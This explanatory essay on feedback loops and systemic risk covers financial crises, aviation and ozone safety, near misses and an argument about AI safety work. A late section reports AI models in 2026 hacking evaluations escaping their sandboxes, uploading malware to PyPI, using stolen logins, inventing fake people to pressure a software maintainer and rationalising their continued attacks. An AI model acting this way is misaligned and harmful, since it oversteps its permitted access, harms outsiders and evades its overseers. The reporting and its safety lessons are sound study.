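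The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) followed this path in the 1990s. It bought bonds that looked cheap, sold similar ones that looked expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. Danielsson and Shin (2002) recount in *Endogenous Risk* that LTCM's success attracted imitators, whose trades narrowed the price gaps and so reduced the profit on each trade. Calm markets encouraged the funds to borrow more, which narrowed the gaps further. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debts, the gaps widened and LTCM collapsed.

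In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested Minsky's idea that calm periods lead to crises, using data on 60 countries and 259 banking crises, with some records going back to 1800. They measured volatility, meaning how much share prices swung from month to month, and compared it with each country's own earlier trend. Long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, most strongly when the calm had lasted five years, but the level of volatility itself did not.

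The researchers had less data on why crises followed long calm periods. In 37 countries since the 1960s, long calm led to excessive lending. In 31 countries since the 1980s, financial companies also took on more debt relative to their capital. The findings fit Minsky's account, but something else, such as cheap credit, could have caused both the calm and the later crisis.

Calm makes a crisis more likely, but most calm years still pass without one. A crisis began in roughly 7 per cent of the about 3,700 country-years in the data. Even if a long calm doubled that rate, a crisis would begin in only about 14 per cent of calm years.

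### Risk that traders create for one another

Danielsson and Shin call risk "endogenous" when the system itself generates or amplifies it. Their example from outside finance is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that some people clung to the side rails. Each walker pushes a little to the left and right, and in a crowd these pushes normally cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which made it move more. Engineers later found that adding walkers made little difference up to 156 people, but ten more made the wobble grow sharply. Shin (2005) pointed out that there were no outward signs of trouble below the threshold.

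Many banks estimate how much they could lose on a bad day and sell assets if falling prices push the estimate too high. This protects a bank if it is the only one selling. But if many banks own similar assets and use similar models, they all sell together and cause the losses they were trying to avoid. Danielsson and Shin compare this to poker, where the result depends on what other players do, and criticise banks for treating risk like roulette, where it doesn't.

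The same behaviour can make markets look safer than they are. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, which Danielsson and Shin wrote with Jean-Pierre Zigrand, argues that active trading by financial institutions reduces everyday volatility but makes extreme events bigger. If so, the trading that helps keep volatility low will also make the next crash worse.

A small fall in share prices can force a heavily indebted fund to sell a large part of its holdings. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100, has borrowed 90, and must keep its debt at 90 per cent of its assets. Its equity, the value of its assets minus its debt, is 10. If share prices fall by 2 per cent, the shares are worth 98 and the equity is 8. At the required ratio, equity of 8 supports only 80 of assets, so the fund has to sell 18, almost a fifth of its shares, and use the money to repay debt.

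What happens next depends on how far the sale lowers the price. Under the table's assumptions, every 18 sold lowers the price by another 1 per cent, and nobody steps in to buy.

| | Initial fall | After first sales | After second | After third | Total fall | Assets left per fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fund | 2% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 68 |
| Three identical funds | 2% | 3% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 13% | 19 |

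With one fund, the feedback factor starts at 0.5 and the spiral soon fades. With three, it starts at 1.5. It falls as the funds shrink, because smaller funds have less to sell, but it drops below 1 only when each fund has shrunk to 56. Each fund follows the same sensible rule in both cases. In practice, bargain hunters usually buy long before the funds have shrunk that far, which is why most price falls don't become crashes.

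Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, and describe a second loop, involving the margin, that can run alongside it. The margin is the part of an asset's price that traders must pay from their own money, which is 10 per cent in the example. If the initial fall frightens lenders into demanding 15 per cent, equity of 8 supports only 53 of assets, and the fund has to sell 45 instead of 18. In October 1987 the margin on a contract for American share-index futures (agreements to trade at a set price on a later date) rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Together, the two spirals do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, like the climate feedbacks in Roe's example.

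Margins can also stabilise a market. When lenders know that a price fall is temporary, lending against the asset becomes safer, so they can ask for less margin. The same price fall can therefore start either a balancing or a reinforcing loop, depending on what lenders believe caused it.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen put the losses on risky American mortgages in 2007 and 2008 at several hundred billion dollars, whereas stock markets had lost over $8 trillion by late 2008. The ratio of the two losses does not measure amplification, since shares would have lost some value in a recession anyway.

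### October 1987: insurance that needed buyers

In the 1980s many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of using computer models to decide when to sell shares or futures as prices fell and buy as prices rose. It could limit one investor's losses as long as others were willing to buy. By autumn 1987 investors were managing about $100 billion this way.

From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October the American market fell by about 10 per cent. According to Danielsson and Shin, the models required about $12 billion of sales, but investors had made only about $4 billion by the weekend. Other traders could guess that more sales were coming and tried to sell first. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. American shares lost about $1 trillion in four trading days, although only 3 per cent of them changed hands.

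The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the initial fall in the October 1987 crash to bad trade figures and a proposed tax change, and blamed mechanical selling for much of what followed. It thought an "illusion of liquidity" had led investors to adopt strategies that were meant to protect them but helped to create the danger, because they needed far more buyers than the market could supply.

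Other officials were less sure. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) reports that portfolio insurers made about 40 per cent of that Monday's futures sales, excluding those by market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell), so other investors made most of them. The exchange where the futures traded concluded that portfolio insurance contributed to the selling but couldn't explain the size of the crash. The acting head of the futures regulator said that the recorded trades did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. The crash is good evidence that shared selling rules can amplify a fall, but nobody has settled how much of this one they caused.

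The losses nearly spread to the payment system. Traders had to make margin payments about ten times the usual size, and their banks were nervous about lending so much. On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, publicly promised to supply cash to the financial system, and its officials telephoned banks to urge them to keep lending. Citicorp's loans to securities firms, normally between $200 million and $400 million, rose to $1.4 billion that day.

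### May 2010: a pause of five seconds

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set a computer program to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. American regulators found that the program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even if the volume was high because other people were selling too.

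The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The traders who normally buy and resell within the day could absorb only a fraction of that. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By the low point, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and began to recover. About 23 minutes after the pause, most shares were back near their earlier prices.

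Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, did not change their pattern of trading during the crash, though many people blamed them for it. Their usual trading was enough to let the market crash when one seller wanted to sell far more than they were prepared to hold.

### March 2023: a run that took two days

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, when interest rates were exceptionally low and technology companies had plenty of cash to deposit. The bank put much of this money into bonds, which lost value when rates rose. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026).

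On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of SVB and found that this balancing loop had acted slowly. Supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal finding until November 2022, and the bank failed before they could finish downgrading its rating. Calm had made both the bankers and the regulators less cautious. SVB's managers had changed their assumptions in ways that reduced the measured risks, and in 2019, after a change in the law, the Federal Reserve had lowered capital and liquidity requirements for banks of this kind. The review concluded that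 tougher rules would probably have made SVB more resilient, though they might not have saved it.

### How well the safeguards last

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because if the government guarantees your savings, you lose nothing by letting other people withdraw first. Banking Dive reported in May 2026 that economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, had studied SVB and two other banks that failed in spring 2023. They found that fully insured depositors "generally did not run", while the largest uninsured depositors were the most likely to run. This is strong evidence that the guarantee weakens the reinforcing loop in a bank run.

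The guarantee also weakens a useful balancing loop, because insured depositors have little reason to avoid a badly run bank. This is an example of what economists call moral hazard, in which protection from a loss makes people less careful to prevent it. In *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018) examined daily account records at a failing bank. Uninsured customers left after bad news from regulators, but the bank replaced most of the money by offering higher interest rates to attract new insured deposits. In 2002 Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found that, across 61 countries, explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. Insurance therefore seems to need good supervisors to monitor banks in place of depositors.

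Taxes and benefits soften recessions with less obvious moral hazard. When incomes fall, people pay less tax and claim more unemployment benefit, so they cut their spending by less and other people lose less income. Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl estimated in 2012 that these automatic changes absorb about 38 per cent of a general fall in incomes in the European Union and 32 per cent in the United States. Suppose each pound of lost income would otherwise cut other people's incomes by 60p, so that an initial loss of £1 grows to £2.50 in total, a gain of 2.5. If taxes and benefits absorb a third of each loss, the 60p becomes 40p and the gain falls to about 1.7.

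Minsky thought government deficits also supported company profits in a slump, which helped more borrowers pay their debts. He saw this as one reason modern economies were less exposed to a collapse like that of 1929 to 1933, but suspected that the same policies encouraged inflation.

The Task Force on the 1987 crash also recommended circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall. The New York Stock Exchange now pauses trading when the S&P 500 index drops by 7 per cent and again at 13 and 20 per cent, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. A pause gives buyers time to arrive and stops automatic orders from setting one another off, and the recovery after a five-second pause in 2010 suggests that it can work. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. On the day of the 1987 crash, the head of the securities regulator mentioned a possible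 halt, and Carlson reports that the news prompted more selling. China introduced circuit breakers at falls of 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had twice closed the market for the day. Circuit breakers may add to the panic if their thresholds are low enough for ordinary bad news to trigger them.

After the 2008 crisis, regulators made banks rely less on debt. The Basel III agreement raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent, including a buffer for hard times. Lower debt reduces forced sales. If the fund in the forced-sale example had equity of 20 and kept its debt at 80 per cent of assets, the same 2 per cent price fall would make it sell 8 instead of 18.

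Òscar Jordà and colleagues, in *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), studied 17 countries since 1870 and found that better-capitalised banking systems were no less likely to have a crisis, but their economies recovered faster afterwards. The first finding would make sense if calm periods led well-capitalised banks to take more risk, though regulators may also have demanded more capital where they saw more danger.

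A fixed capital requirement can even feed a spiral, because a bank that has lost money can meet it by selling assets. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* uses this to explain how individually prudent banks can worsen a crisis. Regulators can avoid the problem by relaxing the rules once a crisis begins. In September 2001, British officials suspended a test that would have pushed life insurers to sell shares into a falling market. Basel III includes a buffer that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. This means regulators have to raise requirements when risk looks lowest and banks complain most, whereas SVB's requirements were loosened in 2019. Risky lending can also move to hedge funds and other companies that the banking rules do not cover.

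### Trading systems built on the same AI models

AI could make traders react more alike. Suppose ten funds use unrelated models, each with a one-in-ten chance of misreading a piece of news and selling. The chance that all ten sell is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and get the same answer from it, the chance is one in ten.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on a small number of AI models, they might take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also said that a trading system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

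Early experiments give some grounds for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with large language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had and were less likely to follow the crowd, but they could be led to herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit.

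The experiment reduces the worry about imitation but not about shared flaws. Two copies of a model can make the same mistake without imitating each other. How serious this is depends on how many firms use the same models for large trades, which officials know little about. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the financial sector's use of AI.

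### Promises that depend on AI's growth

The financing of AI may become a test of Minsky's theory. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, mostly on computing, and expected its annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year. If revenue then grew by 50 per cent a year, it would total about $1.5 trillion over the eight years, barely enough to cover the commitments. At 25 per cent a year, the total would be about $0.5 trillion. Altman expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and spending revenue on better AI could bring in more revenue. Until revenue grows that much, the plan depends on investors continuing to supply money.

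The danger to everyone else depends on who has borrowed. The dot-com crash of 2000 cost shareholders trillions of dollars but caused no American banking crisis, because banks bore relatively little of the loss. In September 2025 Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds to help pay for its expansion, shortly after news that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from it. If a customer's growth slows, a supplier that has borrowed to serve it still owes the money. Not all commitments are debts, though, and companies can renegotiate or delay some of them.

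### When nobody outside can lend

The rescues of 1987 and 2023 worked because a central bank can create money almost instantly and because much of what people were selling still had value. After SVB failed, the American government guaranteed all its deposits, including uninsured ones. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against bonds, which it valued at face value instead of market price. A bank whose bonds had fallen from 100 to 80 could borrow 100 against them, so it no longer had to sell at a loss to pay depositors. The failure still cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

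A lender of last resort has limits even in finance. By 2008 Iceland's three largest banks had grown to nearly ten times the size of the country's economy and owed much of their debt in foreign currencies, which its central bank could not create. The banks collapsed within days of each other, and Iceland had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and other countries.

In a global catastrophe, humanity would have nobody outside to borrow from, and printing money cannot bring back the dead, restore ruined farmland or regain control of a technology. Societies survived all 259 of the banking crises that economists have studied, so although finance is useful for learning how feedback loops behave, it is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a disaster from which humanity would never recover.

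Comparing extinction risks with finance could also make people too pessimistic. Some bankers take risks because they expect a rescue, and nobody can expect to be rescued from extinction. But fear of extinction restrains a company only as much as its managers believe in the danger, and each company still keeps the profit from taking a risk that everyone shares.

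## Do societies learn from accidents before one is beyond repair?

Most accidents, like most financial crises, leave survivors who can change the rules. Accidents lead to investigations, which lead to new rules or designs, which reduce accidents. Only the last link is negative, so the loop is balancing by Maruyama's rule.

The loop weakens as it succeeds, because investigators have fewer accidents to study. Suppose each plane crash teaches engineers enough to cut the crash rate by 1 per cent. A year with 50 crashes would cut the rate by about 40 per cent, but a year with five would cut it by only 5 per cent. An industry that learned only from its disasters would improve quickly at first and then slow down.

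### Why flying kept getting safer

Airline safety improvements have not slowed. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, has tracked passengers' risk of death since the late 1960s, most recently with Jan Reig Torra in 2024. The table uses figures from MIT News and from an AFP report, summarised by MIT News, for 1978 to 2007.

| Period | Boardings per death, worldwide | Improvement on the previous period |
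|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times, in a shorter period |

Overall, flying became about 39 times safer, with the risk halving roughly every nine years. Fortune (2025) noted that the yearly rate of improvement had not fallen, even as the safety record improved. The risk is still far higher in the countries with the worst records, but it roughly halved there too in the latest period.

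*Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) called deaths per passenger mile "a troubled statistic" because most fatal accidents happen around take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one. Figures for a single year can also mislead. In 2017, seven of four billion passengers died, whereas the average risk for that decade would have produced about 500 deaths.

Aviation kept getting safer partly because it learned to study near misses. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the American government opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, and offered pilots protection from most penalties if they promptly reported their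 own unintentional errors. Crash investigators also work separately from prosecutors, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

Even this loop can be too slow. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused a new flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. America's aviation regulator estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and American airlines could not fly it for 20 months.

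### The ozone layer: acting on a theory

Governments began to protect the ozone layer before anyone had seen serious damage. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

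The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research, but set no limits on production. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them. In September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

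Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, modelled a world in which production of these chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. That world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics barely changes until about 2053, then almost vanishes within five years, because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. A society that waited for clear damage over the tropics before regulating CFCs would have acted far too late.

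A United Nations scientific assessment released in January 2023 projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic recovery would come almost 80 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Monitoring has also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again.

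This is the best case for self-correction on a global scale, but other dangers may lack its advantages. Most of the world's CFCs came from a few companies that could afford to develop substitutes. The damage was also slow and reversible. Governments had 13 years to negotiate, and when the first treaty proved too weak, they still had time to write a stricter one.

### Near misses that teach nothing

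Near misses let societies learn without the harm of an accident, but only if somebody studies them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come too close. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The regulator had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

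Secrecy makes this failure more likely. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched military archives for accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons, to test Perrow's theory against the Berkeley researchers' more hopeful findings. One false alarm came on 28 October 1962, the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis. The air force had hurriedly turned several radars towards Cuba, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey. Just before nine o'clock, its operators told national air defence headquarters that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.

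Headquarters sent out an alert, but 9:02 passed and nobody detected an explosion. The operators then worked out that they had been running a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite rose above the horizon, and had mistaken the combination for an attack.

Two safeguards should have exposed the mistake sooner. Other radars covered the same area but were not working. Another office normally told the operators when satellites would pass, but its staff had been reassigned because of the crisis. A second check helps much less if the emergency that makes it necessary can also disable it.

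In November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard, took off before radar and satellite crews confirmed that there was no attack. The air force moved its testing to a separate site, which fixed that fault but didn't prevent a different one. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused another false alarm by putting the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles.

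Sagan found that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons had strong reasons not to learn. Commanders could present each false alarm as proof that the safeguards worked, blame a junior operator, or keep the details from outsiders who might have asked for a redesign. The checks deserve some credit for the fact that nobody launched a missile, but we can't tell from the record how much was due to good design and how much to luck. The research left Sagan more pessimistic about nuclear safety.

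People also misread near misses that they have no motive to hide, so a close call can make a risky decision look safe. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had gone smoothly.

### Alarm that misses its target

Rules usually change only after an accident has alarmed enough people, and their alarm may have little to do with the danger. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues described how news of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials and neighbours, each of whom can make the hazard seem more or less serious. The reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations.

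A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia fits this description. Scavengers broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned clinic. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, but more than 100,000 queued for radiation checks. Hotels elsewhere turned away people from the city, and sales of the region's farm produce fell sharply.

Both too much alarm and too little can lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in a year. By contrast, radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes thousands of lung cancers a year but attracts little attention because it is natural and kills people one at a time.

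Describing public alarm as "amplification" means assuming that somebody knows the right level of alarm. That is reasonable for road deaths, which statisticians can count, but much less so for a new technology, where a small accident may reveal that the experts misunderstood the system. People who worried after Three Mile Island were responding partly to the operators' confusion, which was evidence about other reactors even though few people, if any, died from the radiation.

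### Does protection invite risk?

Safety rules may create the same kind of moral hazard as deposit insurance. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the standards that America imposed on new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that these standards should have reduced deaths by about a fifth, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, which he attributed to protected drivers taking more risks.

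Drivers would have to behave much more dangerously to cancel out the benefit of seat belts completely. Belts cut a front-seat occupant's chance of dying in a serious crash by about 45 per cent, so belted drivers would have to crash about 82 per cent more often (1/0.55 ≈ 1.82) for as many front-seat occupants to die. Any extra crashes would also endanger pedestrians, whom seat belts do not protect.

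Later research found much less of this effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that belts saved lives overall, though fewer than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) did find that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but the drivers still suffered fewer injuries. Unlike most commuters, racing drivers win prizes for going faster, so how much of the added safety people give up probably depends on what they gain by taking more risk.

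The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on land that will flood when the defences fail. Suppose a river floods 1,000 homes once every 20 years, an average of 50 homes a year. A levee reduces the frequency to once every 200 years. If the number of homes stays the same, the average drops to five a year. If it grows to 15,000, the average rises to 75, and all 15,000 homes flood at once.

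New Orleans took this path after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Raymond Burby, who studied disaster policy, reported in 2006 that army engineers had justified a new levee system partly by the development it would allow, which made up 79 per cent of the benefits they claimed. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences and flooded about four fifths of the city.

Levees also interrupt learning by stopping the small floods that would have reminded residents which areas flood. When the first flood in decades comes, more people live there and they have less experience of flooding. Drivers, by contrast, still see minor crashes often.

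### The argument that safety work makes AI more dangerous

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures for AI could work like the levees. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

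Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure will certainly happen (they suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people). Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be. Third, safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails. Fourth, nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse. Together, the premises imply that people should not make AI safer.

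Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and that the potential damage grows by 50 per cent a year. If the chance of a first failure is 50 per cent each year, the expected damage from that failure is

0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 1.5) = 2

If potential damage grows by 50 per cent a year, a safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 40 per cent delays the first failure by only half a year on average, but raises the expected damage from 2 to 4 (0.4/(1 − 0.6 × 1.5)). If potential damage grew by 10 per cent a year, the same measure would raise the expected damage only from 1.11 to 1.18.

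Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. AI could help to build defences, but even if these kept pace with the danger on average, a temporary lapse would do more harm the later it came.

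Aviation partly answers the argument by Cappelen and colleagues. It relies on fallible pilots, mechanics and regulators, yet it became 39 times safer because a fatal crash usually requires several errors at once. But one crash can kill only the people on board and nearby, so airlines never needed to be perfect. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point when they exempt maintenance checklists from their argument.

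Another reply is to accept that failures will happen and limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to an antiviral drug for a known virus, but they doubt that such measures could contain a final catastrophe. They also think mitigation might change the timing of failures, and that a few very late failures could outweigh many early ones. In a climbing analogy, they concede that handles fixed to the rock might be an excellent idea, because they make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab.

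The third reply is that we should measure total expected damage, not the damage from the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can only save the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. In the numerical example, if people carried on developing AI after every failure, and no failure affected the next, the safety measure would reduce total expected damage over any fixed period by a fifth. So the argument works only if the first failure stops people developing AI, or at least makes them more careful.

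Cappelen and colleagues answer that a small disaster might provoke precautions that prevent a larger one, just as the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. Yet they also say that institutions would probably learn from failure too slowly to keep up with AI. If people learn well from small failures, a catastrophic one is less certain than the first premise assumes, but if they learn badly, letting an early failure happen adds victims and prevents little.

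### AI models that attacked real systems during tests

In summer 2026 several AI companies had failures that were small enough to learn from. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) reports that they had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

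The models had been doing hacking exercises, in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

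At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finding excuses to continue, and that the model was reckless about causing harm. Anthropic had explained away a warning, much as the commanders Sagan described did, but it corrected itself within weeks and published the record for others to check.

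The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a separate case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

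AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out what the models could do. It accepted that it should have reconsidered this sooner as models improved. The task instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very hard to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). But AISI says some runs went wrong even when the instructions were correct.

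AISI and Anthropic both changed how they test models. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases, and its pre-release checks now include tests that have no permitted solution. Cutting a test off from the internet makes an attack on outsiders less likely and limits the damage if a model tries one.

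Later Anthropic models did better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and another new model, Opus 5.5, in none. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

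The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which makes the results less informative. Anthropic found some evidence that extra training had reduced the biased reasoning, but could not identify a single cause of that reasoning. It therefore knows less about why the new model is safer than an aircraft engineer usually knows about why replacing a cracked part makes the next flight safer.

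Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also arranged a review with METR. These investigations depend on the organisations' cooperation, whereas a plane crash investigator can demand evidence by law.

Governments responded more slowly than the companies. Forkast reports that the American congressman Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, said in August that AISI's findings made it more urgent to pass the bill by the end of the year. In October, CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies for information. The commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating possible violations. Its subpoenas can establish what happened, but they don't set a safety standard.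 Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

An amendment in force from 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU agreed the delay before most of the incidents became public, so it was not a response to them. The duties mainly concern AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and medical devices, and would have done little to prevent a model from attacking outsiders during a laboratory's own test.

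Governments have a reasonable case for taking time over rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The summer's incidents supplied some of the missing evidence while doing little harm. Writing rules from it will take longer than training another model, and the next model may fail in a way that nobody has tested for.

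## Does rivalry escalate or settle?

If a rival carries on, a company that delays its next model to learn from an accident may lose customers, and a country that delays a weapon may fear attack. If each side hurries because the other does, their rivalry is a reinforcing loop, and whether it escalates or settles depends on whether anything restrains it strongly enough.

### Richardson's equations

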